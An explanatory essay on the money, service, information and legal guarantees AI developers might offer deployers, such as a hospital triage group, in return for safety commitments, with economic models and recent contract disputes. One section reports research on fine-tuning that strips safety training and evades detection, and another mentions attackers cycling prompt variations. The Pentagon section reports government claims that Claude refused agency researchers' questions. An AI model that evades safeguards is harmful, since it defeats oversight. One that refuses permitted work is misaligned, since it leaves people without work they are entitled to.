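# Guarantees for companies that deploy AI models, in exchange for safety commitments

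## The parties, the safety commitments and the kinds of guarantee

Most organisations that use advanced AI buy access to a model from one of the few companies that train such models, and build it into their own products or working processes. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company or public body that uses it is the deployer. As a condition of the sale, the deployer usually makes safety commitments, which are undertakings meant to prevent harm. It may agree, for example, to keep the model away from certain tasks, to have people check its output, or to accept losing the model at short notice if it proves dangerous. These commitments cost the deployer money and restrict what it can do, while much of the benefit goes to other people, which raises the question of what the deployer should get in return. A guarantee, in the broad sense, is a promise to provide the deployer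 with money, service, information or legal protection.

### From the developer to the patient

A hypothetical hospital group wants help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, in its several emergency departments. It rents a general-purpose language model from a developer through an API, a connection that lets the hospital's software send text to the model and get text back. The group's engineers write standing instructions for the model, train it further on several years of triage notes and link it to the patient record system. The resulting assistant reads a patient's complaint and vital signs and proposes an urgency level, which a triage nurse accepts or changes. If the assistant mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and the nurse accepts its ranking, the patient may die waiting. If the developer switches the model off, the nurses must sort patients unaided, with whatever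 triage staff the group still employs.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain with four links: a developer, a deployer who adapts the model, a user who obtains output from it, and a recipient who feels the effects without having had any part in producing them. The hospital group is deployer and user at once, and the patient is the recipient. Real chains are often longer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add the suppliers of data and computing power, and the hosting services through which many customers reach a model, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. A hospital that buys through a host may therefore have its contract with a company that did not train the model. (The EU's AI Act uses its own names for these roles and attaches duties to each.)

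Developers and the people who use their models know different things about the risks. Developers know a good deal about how their models fail, but not what each customer will do with them. Users know the consequences of a failure, but may never have heard of the defect that causes it. Suppose a developer's testers have noticed that the model loses details in long notes that mix two languages, and they consider this a minor flaw. A hospital group that uses the model knows that a quarter of its patients arrive with notes like that, and that at night a single nurse has less than a minute to check each suggestion. Neither has reason to see the danger without knowing what the other knows.

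Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the facts about a risk stay scattered among companies. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; they may not realise that they have created a risk; and some risks arise only from the way one company's component works with another's. More openness from suppliers would solve only the first problem. A fault that arises from the combination of model, extra training and record system does not exist until the hospital switches the assistant on, so somebody has to look for it there and report it back to the suppliers. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI services, funded this research, though the conclusion, that regulators should take more account of suppliers' part in creating risk, hardly favours it.

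Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that each organisation take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information and capability, or substantially more than others in the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply the least-cost avoider principle from law and economics, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They take this to make deployers responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures in the application. Both rules work tolerably well in clear cases, making the hospital group responsible for the layout of the nurse's screen and the developer responsible for defects in the model. The case of the notes in two languages is harder, because the hospital could avoid that harm at little cost by sending such patients straight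 to a nurse, but only once somebody has told it about the defect.

### What developers ask of deployers

Developers, and in some proposals legislators, ask deployers to:

- keep the model out of forbidden or unapproved uses;
- leave the safety filters on, and not help anyone to get round them;
- have a qualified person review consequential output before anyone acts on it;
- log inputs and outputs, and let someone keep the records for a set time;
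- report incidents in which the system causes harm or nearly does;
- accept a safety withdrawal, in which the developer restricts, rolls back or switches off the model because of a safety concern.

Use limits alone can decide which supplier the hospital group may buy from. The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited use in clinical practice and for medical advice. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows triage but classes it as high-risk, whether the model interprets a patient's symptoms or sets a patient's priority. Someone with the right training and the authority to change the recommendation must review it before it takes effect, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, waives prior review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as granting access to a healthcare programme. A triage ranking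 is unlikely to qualify, because moving one patient up the queue moves others down.

Human review is expensive and may achieve little. Curl and Rozenshtein note the objection that reviewers come to rubber-stamp what the machine proposes. A nurse with under a minute per patient is likely to do this, and the hospital group would still have to pay the nurse's wages.

Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers (April 2025 version) has a longer list of requirements. Customers must put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, test the applications continuously and give users a channel for complaints. If an application acts on its own, people must be able to monitor it and step in. A customer that breaks the code may lose access, at Microsoft's sole discretion. The code's reporting duty covers abuse and illegal use, which is narrower than a duty to report accidents.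 Broader incident reporting by deployers was still a proposal when Curl and Rozenshtein surveyed the field in March 2026, and they thought the main difficulty was defining an incident for systems with so many uses. The hospital would face this difficulty from the first day, because nurses revise each other's triage decisions all the time, and it is not obvious whether every patient the assistant ranks too low is an incident, or only those who come to harm.

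Record-keeping can conflict with the deployer's existing duties. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, because sophisticated misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts and is hard to spot in any one of them. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. It announced an alternative that leaves the records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems still scan the traffic for serious misuse, but warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Until this arrangement is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero retention for internal applications. A hospital with confidential patient records could care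 more about who holds the logs than about whether they exist.

Of the safety commitments, withdrawal gives the least warning. Barrett and colleagues quote guidance from the US standards agency NIST that deployment should stop "in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risks. A homework helper can be stopped safely in any manner, but stopping the system at the triage desk can itself hurt people. The hospital group therefore cannot sensibly accept the commitment without asking how the system would be stopped.

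### How a deployer can weaken a model's safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse some requests and add filters around the models. A deployer that modifies a model can undo part of this work, sometimes without knowing it. Williams and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of data, as modification. They also count changes outside the model, such as new prompts or software that lets the model use tools. The hospital group makes all of these changes.

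The evidence they gather is mostly about fine-tuning. Researchers have removed a model's safety training at fairly low cost while largely preserving its abilities. Others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through an API to act on harmful instructions, evading the defences meant to detect this. One team found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data could also degrade a model's safety behaviour, which is more worrying for a well-meaning hospital. It might train a model only on old triage notes and end up with one that recommends drug doses it would previously have declined to give, and nobody would notice without testing.

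Added capability is a separate source of risk. In a 2023 survey of ways to improve a finished model, Davidson and colleagues found that most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Improvements of that size can take a model beyond the capabilities its developer tested.

These experiments all date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that have since been superseded, so the size of the effect may be different today. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to show that a modification was the cause. The argument for controls therefore rests more on a known mechanism than on documented harm. The duties they consider for companies that modify models include testing the modified version,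 adding safeguards where the original ones have changed, updating the documentation and reporting safety incidents to the developer. Developers could also monitor fine-tuning and revoke access when it compromises safeguards. But a deployer with only API access may struggle to find out what its modifications have broken. A duty to retest is more useful if the developer supplies the tests, which is already a kind of guarantee to the deployer.

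### What a deployer can get in return

Guarantees differ in what they promise and in who stands behind them.

| Promise | What the hospital group would get | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payment of its own losses, or of a patient's claim against it | Developer, insurer or a public compensation fund |
| Service | Continued access, notice before withdrawal or a substitute model | Developer |
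| Information | Known defects, test results, news of incidents elsewhere | Developer, in some cases because the law requires it |
| Outside checking | An audit or certificate from an independent body | Developer or insurer that commissions it, or a state that licenses the auditors |
| Legal protection | Less exposure to lawsuits or penalties if it meets set conditions | State |

What a guarantee can cover depends on who gives it. An insurer has money set aside for claims but cannot repair the model or keep it running. The developer can do both, and it knows the model's defects. A developer may agree to pay the damages a hospital owes a patient, but only the law can limit the patient's right to claim them, because the patient has signed no contract with the developer, the insurer or the hospital.

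Four contract terms recur. A warranty is a promise that a product has a stated quality. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, usually by outsiders. A liability cap sets the most that a party must pay under the contract, and a carve-out exempts stated events from a promise or a cap. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which a new agreement replaced in January 2026, had all four. The company warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but expressly did not warrant that output would be accurate. It agreed to indemnify customers if a third party claimed that the services infringed its intellectual property, with a carve-out for claims that arose from the customer's fine-tuning or other modifications. Each side's liability was capped at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, except for indemnities and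 serious misconduct.

In the triage assistant example, these terms give the hospital group very little protection. A wrong urgency level breaches a warranty only if the documentation promised a correct one, and the copyright indemnity doesn't cover a patient's injury. The customer also agreed to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's application, so if the patient sued the developer, the hospital might have had to pay for that too. A pilot project could have even less protection, because OpenAI's *Service Terms* provide no indemnity for features in preview or beta.

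Promises about service are also limited. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, the successor contract, requires the company to notify customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do. This only guarantees notice, so the triage desk would still need a replacement model.

A safe harbor, by contrast, is a legal rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. For instance, a legislature might shield a hospital from certain negligence claims if a licensed independent verification organization (an outside body that assesses AI systems against safety standards) had approved the hospital's AI system.

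Private contracts can also tie a guarantee to safety commitments, and at least one large supplier has written one that does. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, the company defends customers of its Azure OpenAI service against certain intellectual property claims over the model's output if they have taken specified precautions. The customer must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test its own product for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep the test report. For open-ended text generation, it must also run one filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks attempts to get around the model's restrictions. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers generally have six months to comply. To have Microsoft take over a claim, a customer must show that it met every condition. The guarantee covers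 only copyright and related claims, so it would not help the patient with the heart attack, but a guarantee against other harms could have the same kind of conditions.

Whether any such bargain would work for the hospital group depends on three tests, and a guarantee can pass one and fail another. The first is whether a deployer would accept the guarantee, given what the commitment costs. A refund of a month's fees may be reliable, but no hospital would pay for round-the-clock human review to get it. The second is whether the guarantee is credible, meaning that whoever gave it will be able and willing to honour it. A young company can offer to pay for every injury its model causes, and a hospital may gladly sign, but the first large verdict could bankrupt the company. The third is whether the hospital can enforce the guarantee. A developer may publicly pledge to give 90 days' notice before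 retiring a model and have every commercial reason to do so, but if the pledge appears in no contract and no regulator polices it, the hospital may have no remedy if the notice doesn't come.

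## How a deployer weighs a guarantee against a safety commitment

Whether a deployer would accept a guarantee in exchange for a safety commitment is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the developer asks the hospital group to have a trained nurse review every urgency level that the assistant proposes, and offers to cover some of the group's losses if an accident happens anyway. The decision depends on these quantities:

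- c, the yearly cost of the reviews;
- p₀, the yearly chance of an accident without the reviews, and p₁, the chance with them;
- L, what an accident costs the group;
- K, the most that the developer will pay;
- q, the chance that the group actually gets the money after an accident.

Assume that the group is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average cost, so that a 1% chance of losing $5 million is as bad as a certain loss of $50,000. If it refuses the deal, its average yearly cost is p₀L. If it accepts, it pays c and still loses p₁L on average, but it gets back q·p₁·min(L, K), where min(L, K) is the smaller of the loss and the cap. It should accept if

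c ≤ (p₀ − p₁)L + q·p₁·min(L, K).

The first term on the right is the value to the group of having fewer accidents, and the second is the value of the guarantee.

In an invented example, p₀ is 2%, p₁ is 1%, L is $5 million, c is $60,000 and q is 0.8. Fewer accidents are worth $50,000 a year to the group, so the reviews cost $10,000 more than they save, and the guarantee has to make up the difference. If the group pays $200,000 a year in fees and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the guarantee adds only $1,600. The total benefit is then $51,600, less than the $60,000 cost, so the group should refuse. The lowest cap it can accept is $1.25 million, and that minimum rises quickly if the group doubts that it will be paid.

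| Chance of payment (q) | Yearly benefit with a $200,000 cap | Lowest acceptable cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $51,600 | $1.25 million |
| 0.5 | $51,000 | $2 million |
| 0.2 | $50,400 | $5 million (the whole loss) |
| 0.1 | $50,200 | None |

Below q = 0.2, even a promise to pay the whole loss is not enough.

Other guarantees affect other parts of the rule. A safety withdrawal has no running cost, but a 3% yearly chance of a $2 million shutdown also has an expected cost of $60,000 a year. Having a substitute model would lower that figure. A warning about a known defect lowers p₁, and a safe harbor lowers L for a deployer that meets its conditions.

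### Why payment must depend on proof

A carelessly written guarantee can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the developer owes the $1.25 million after any accident, whether or not the nurses did their reviews. With q at 0.8, the group recovers an average of $1 million of each $5 million loss, so an accident now costs it only $4 million. The reviews are then worth (p₀ − p₁)(L − qK), or $40,000 a year, but they cost $60,000, so the group takes the guarantee and skips them. Without the guarantee, the reviews were worth $50,000 to the group, so the offer has weakened its incentive to do them. Skipping the reviews also doubles the developer's average payout from $10,000 to $20,000 a year, and the developer gets no extra safety in return for the guarantee.

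If the developer pays only when the group can prove that the reviews took place, a group that skips them loses the cover, and the original rule applies again. Microsoft's copyright commitment works this way, requiring a customer to show that it met every condition.

The proof has to be fairly good, though not perfect. Let r be the chance that a group that skipped the reviews collects anyway after an accident. Such a group has more accidents to claim for, so the guarantee adds to the incentive only if r·p₀ is less than q·p₁. With the figures above, r must be below 0.4. At 0.4, the reviews are worth $50,000 again, however high the cap.

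Strict conditions also hurt honest deployers. Suppose the developer would pay 80% of valid claims that have complete records, but the group can produce those records for only five valid claims in eight. Then q falls to 0.5 and the lowest acceptable cap rises to $2 million. Some commitments are much easier to prove than others. A log can show that a safety filter was on all year, but a log of a nurse clicking "accept" 300 times in a night is poor evidence that the nurse reviewed anything.

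### Hidden quality and warranties as signals

A simpler way for the developer to close a gap of $10,000 is to take that amount off the yearly fee of any customer that does the reviews. On average, this would cost the developer the same as the $1.25 million cap, and the hospital group would not have to worry about q. The usual economic argument for a guarantee over a rebate is that a guarantee can give the buyer information about the product.

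Akerlof (1970) explains the problem of hidden quality in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of second-hand cars. In the model, quality varies evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to the owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and buyers will pay only 0.75 for it. At any lower price, owners withdraw the better of the remaining cars and buyers again offer less than the price, so no cars are sold. Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract this, starting with guarantees, which move the risk from buyer to seller. Brand names also help, because a disappointed customer can stop buying the brand.

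Deployers are better placed than the buyers in that model. They can test an AI model before they commit, and most developers have a reputation to protect. But an accident that happens once in a hundred years of use will probably not show up in a six-week trial. Customers may therefore not pay extra to a developer that has spent heavily on preventing such accidents, because they can't see the difference.

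A warranty can help a deployer tell the two kinds of developer apart. Suppose two models look alike to the hospital group, but even with nurse review, one leads to an accident in 1% of years and the other in 3%. A $1.25 million guarantee, honoured 80% of the time, costs the better developer an average of $10,000 a year per customer and the worse one $30,000, whereas a rebate costs them both the same. In 1977, Michael Spence developed a similar economic model, in which many sellers compete and firms with better products offer larger warranties. Buyers in Spence's model have to know how warranties usually relate to quality, which is hard to know in a new market.

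Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the stronger conclusion that rational buyers will refuse anything less than a full warranty from a single seller they have never dealt with. If a seller of boxed apples will say only that a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Warranties work in a similar way. A buyer with a full warranty is equally well off whether or not the product fails, so doesn't need to know how likely failure is. A seller who offers less must expect to gain at the buyer's expense, so a rational buyer suspects poor quality.

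By this reasoning, the hospital group should think the worst of any developer whose terms disclaim accuracy. It would be strange if every seller failed that test, so the conditions of the argument probably do not hold. Grossman assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, that both sides can easily verify a failure afterwards, and that the buyer's conduct does not affect the chance of failure. None of these assumptions is safe at a triage desk. Grossman was also puzzled that warranties are not more common, noting that people can buy theft insurance, but not from the firm that sold them the burglar alarm.

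The size of a warranty is an even poorer guide to quality when buyers can be careless. In *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard*, Lutz changed Grossman's model so that the buyer's effort affects breakdowns, and found that a limited warranty with a low price can then signal a good product. A guarantee's value as a signal also depends on whether the seller intends to pay. If the worse developer expects to honour only one claim in ten, the guarantee costs it $3,750 a year per customer, less than the better developer pays for a guarantee it intends to honour.

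For AI, the weakest assumption is probably that the seller knows the failure rate. With the figures above, the reviews would pay for themselves if p₀ were 2.2% instead of 2%, and the group would need no guarantee. Telling those two rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take a year of accident records from about 20,000 similar deployers, all using the same version of the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, remarks that for insurers, the probability of a rare risk from a new technology is in practice very uncertain, and will stay so for some time. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which benefits from demand for cover, though this point makes the business sound harder. A developer facing the same uncertainty may refuse to offer a large warranty simply because it can't price it.

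### When both sides can take care

The safety of the triage assistant depends on the developer's training and testing and on the hospital group's supervision, and neither can fully observe what the other does. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, studied warranties under these conditions. In their model, a buyer and seller agree on a price and a warranty, and then the seller chooses how good to make the product and the buyer chooses how carefully to use it. Both are risk-neutral, so the warranty has no value as insurance and matters only for the incentives it creates. Without a warranty, the seller saves money by cutting quality, but a warranty that covers the whole loss gives the buyer no reason to take care. The best available contract usually covers part of the loss, so that each side has some reason to prevent it.

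How much care is lost depends on how the two sides' efforts interact. *Double Moral Hazard*, by Coricelli and Luini, explains that under a partial warranty both sides do too little if each one's effort makes the other's more productive. If one side's effort can replace the other's, the result is ambiguous. Triage involves both kinds of interaction. A better model leaves fewer mistakes for a nurse to catch, but a nurse who knows where the model tends to fail will catch more of them.

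In the hospital example, halving p₁ to 0.5% through better training would prevent $25,000 of average yearly losses at each hospital group but save the developer only $5,000 in payouts. A higher cap would give the developer more incentive to prevent losses and the hospital less. Proof of compliance eases this conflict, because the contract can then require the care that the hospital can prove, and the parties can set the cap with the developer's incentives in mind. The contract still can't cover how attentive a nurse is to each case, which is a reason to leave the hospital some of the loss.

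Another solution is to limit how long the cover lasts. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, a later model by Cooper and Ross (1988), the seller builds in quality once, while the buyer has to take care for as long as the product lasts. Under certain conditions, generous cover that ends early gives both the right incentives. This suits a washing machine better than an AI model that the developer updates after the sale. If cover ran out six months after the triage desk opened, the developer would have no money at stake in an update it released in month seven. A contract could restart the cover with each new version of the model.

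Developers have some reason to invest in safety even without a guarantee. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the firms bear the losses from accidents, but the provider can bargain for a higher access fee if its model is safer. The provider may still invest too little, because the fee gives it only part of the gain. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete with one another. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. An extension that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results, so moving losses to the developer might change less than expected, at least where the two sides can renegotiate the fee.

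Asking only deployers to do more for safety may make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it, and finds that a weak safety requirement on the specialists alone can have this effect. One possible explanation is that the developer does less safety work because it expects its customers to do it. Tsoy models competition and bargaining in more detail and finds no such effect, so the result may depend on the game's setup. A hospital group that agrees to review every ranking would still be wise to ask what testing the developer will keep doing.

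### Companies too poor to pay

A promise to pay $1.25 million is worth little from a company that doesn't have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how such companies behave before an accident. A party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as though it were $30,000, because that is all it can lose, and so takes too little care. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the victim would otherwise bear.

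This applies to deployers as well as developers. A start-up might sell the same triage service to small clinics and face the same $5 million loss, but have only $3 million. Having fewer accidents is worth $30,000 a year to the start-up, compared with $50,000 to the hospital group. The first $2 million of any guarantee is worth nothing to the start-up, because it would go bankrupt anyway and the money would go to its creditors. Even if the developer guaranteed the full $5 million, the benefits would total $54,000 with q at 0.8, which is less than the reviews cost. The start-up would therefore turn down the reviews whatever the guarantee's cap, but would agree to them for a $30,000 rebate.

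According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, providers of AI legal help are often early-stage companies with limited funds, and many limit their liability in their terms of service.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. If a court accepted the reviews as proper care, and the whole loss consisted of legal claims, doing the reviews would save the start-up its entire expected liability of $60,000, which is exactly what they cost. Later economists have pointed out that spending on care can be cheap for a poor company, because after an accident its creditors would have taken the money anyway. At a 1% chance of an accident, this saving is worth only $600 to the start-up.

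Trout asked whether an unexpected liability of $20 billion would exceed what the large developers could pay. This seemed extremely unlikely for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, plausible for many of the start-ups, and hard to judge for OpenAI. Those judgments rest on finances from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a lot since. Trout also thinks the standard model is too simple, because it counts only a company's present assets. A developer that expects large profits has much more to lose than the cash it holds, and may try to keep its other customers by paying a claim it could have escaped.

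But the answer can change with the number of deployers who claim at once. Suppose a developer gives the $1.25 million guarantee to 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of an accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the developer should expect about ten claims a year, and a reserve of $25 million will cover them in almost every year. If one defect in a shared model causes all the accidents, each year has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $1.25 billion in claims, and the same reserve would cover only 2% of each claim. Trout gives the example of an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns.

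A deployer should therefore estimate q for the kind of accident it is likely to have. If half of the hospital group's risk comes from shared defects that would bankrupt the developer, and half from local accidents with a q of 0.8, the overall q is about 0.4 and the lowest acceptable cap doubles to $2.5 million. One remedy is to require the developer to hold enough assets to cover its promise, or to insure it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also keep out small companies whose activities would be worthwhile, and that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are.

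### Harm to people outside the contract

The hospital group's L includes only what the group itself pays. Suppose an accident also costs patients and their families $15 million that they never recover. The reviews then prevent an average of $200,000 of harm a year and cost $60,000, so they are worth doing. The group would still refuse to do them without a guarantee or a rebate, because it receives only $50,000 of the benefit. This is the best economic reason for somebody else to make up the difference. For the same reason, a guarantee can fully satisfy the hospital group without compensating the patients.

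Market pressure is also weaker when the victims are outsiders. Customers harmed by a faulty product can buy a different one, which gives the seller a reason to fix it, so Trout expects liability to matter more for harm to outsiders. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, considered who should pay when the user of a product injures a third party. If users can pay in full, holding them alone responsible is best. If they can't, that rule leads to careless use, too few safety features and too much use of the product. When users are all alike, the best rule makes the user pay first and the manufacturer cover whatever the user cannot.

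A developer that sells to a homework app and a triage desk at the same price would be covering very different risks. It would have good reason to ask customers, before the sale, how they plan to use the model and how much they could pay if something went wrong.

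## What deployers have accepted and refused so far

Real deployers may not weigh a guarantee the way the hospital group's arithmetic suggests. The evidence comes from what they ask for, what they sign, and what they do when they dislike the terms. A buyer loses nothing by asking for more, so requests show which terms matter to buyers but not what they would give up to get them. Signed contracts show which terms both sides accepted, though mostly for customers large enough to negotiate. Changing supplier costs money, so a company that does it evidently has strong reasons, but these are harder to identify because the new supplier usually differs in price and quality as well as in safety terms.

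### Surveys and negotiations

A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between invented offers that differ in several features at once, including price. From the choices, a researcher can work out how much each feature counts. A common model gives each offer a score,

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − αP,

where the x's are features of the offer, P is its yearly price, and people more often pick the offer with the higher score. Dividing a feature's weight β by α gives the amount that buyers would pay for it. Suppose a price rise of $10,000 lowers the score by 0.1 and an outside safety certificate raises it by 0.15. Buyers would then pay about $15,000 a year for the certificate. If a requirement to let the developer keep logs lowered the score by 0.6, the developer would have to take $60,000 a year off the price to make up for it.

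A good experiment on safety commitments would survey the people who approve AI purchases in hospitals, banks and software companies, not the engineers who use the models. It would ask them to choose between offers that differ in how long the developer keeps data, which uses it forbids, how much it pays after an accident and how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model. The offers would also state whether each promise is in the contract or only in a public pledge, which would show how much less buyers value promises they can't enforce. Respondents should be able to reject every offer and run a free downloadable model instead, since many real buyers can do that.

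Some answers wouldn't fit the formula. If a bank's lawyers reject every offer that includes outside logging, for example, no discount will change their decision. Survey answers may also differ from real purchases, because respondents spend no money and a real purchase may need approval from the legal, security and finance departments.

Contract negotiations involve real money, but outsiders rarely see them. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, from a law firm that advises both buyers and sellers, describes sophisticated buyers pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes. Vendors resist some of this, but more deals now include accuracy thresholds and require vendors to fix problems when output falls short. The firm gives no figures, and its clients can afford specialist lawyers, so a small clinic's contract probably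 looks different. The firm also finds that customers neglect exit terms, such as continued access during the changeover, until they want to change vendor. Weak demand for a guarantee may therefore mean only that buyers haven't needed it yet.

### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

Customers' reactions to the retention rule for Fable 5 are some of the best evidence of what deployers will accept. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and also applied on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so customers could not avoid it by switching hosts. It affected only organisations that had arranged for zero retention.

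Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives an example of the misuse that the rule is meant to catch, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic made some promises in return for the data. By default, none of its employees can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example when an automated system has flagged them, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

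For many customers this was not enough. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that they could keep zero retention on older Claude models. A day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft, whose cloud service offers Fable 5, was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, wrote that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

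Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that retention "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic issued the statement on June 12, when a government order forced it to switch Fable 5 off for all customers. The shutdown makes it hard to tell how much business the retention rule alone would have lost. In an August risk report, Anthropic called the rule a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

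Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that OpenAI was testing by August 19. It scans for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning without the underlying text. The customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

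Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the records and review the warnings themselves. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers on the design, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. The work must therefore have started before OpenAI's announcement, although the timing suggests competitive pressure.

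Anthropic reports that their objections were mostly about who holds the data and who may read it. A company that gives confidential data to a new vendor may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts with them. Rules on privileged legal material or drug-safety reports may also restrict who can read a flagged conversation, and the company's own staff are already cleared to do so. Anthropic charges nothing extra for the new system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

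These customers accepted automated monitoring by the developer but would not let the developer hold their records. Anthropic responded by making the commitment easier to keep rather than paying customers to accept it. In the decision rule for the hospital group, this lowers c and leaves K unchanged. It was probably the better choice, since a payment would not have released a bank from its duties to its own clients.

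The arrangement suits large companies best. A bank has a security team to deal with the warnings, but a small clinic may have nobody to read them. The arrangement may also weaken the safeguard when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would receive the warnings. Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to all traffic, which reduces this problem, but they won't catch every slow, scattered attack.

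In late November 2026, 30-day retention was still the default, including for the newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic offers temporary zero retention for internal applications, but may change or withdraw it. The hospital group's triage desk might count as an internal application, while a start-up that sells the same assistant to clinics would depend on the terms it could negotiate with Anthropic. Either would be unwise to promise patients zero retention based on an offer that Anthropic can withdraw.

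### The Pentagon's refusal of use limits

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is also a deployer, and it refused a safety commitment outright. It had used Claude since 2024 and signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025, worth $200 million according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Under the department's wording, Anthropic would have no contractual ground for objecting to any form of surveillance that Congress or the courts allowed.

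According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have ruled out little that it planned to do, and it probably objected mainly to letting a supplier set them. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

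The government also had a more practical reason, as the department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government cited in court. In one, Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

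Anthropic did not object to military work as such. In February 2026, its chief executive stressed the importance of using AI to defend democracies and pointed out that national security agencies already used Claude widely (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). In court, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about safety. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a new hearing. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

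The ban was a supply-chain risk designation, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced after the talks failed and formally issued on March 3, 2026. It stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they may use it elsewhere. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Title 10 procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
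|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Declined to pause it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Found it unlawful in August | Upheld it, 2–1, on September 25 |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |

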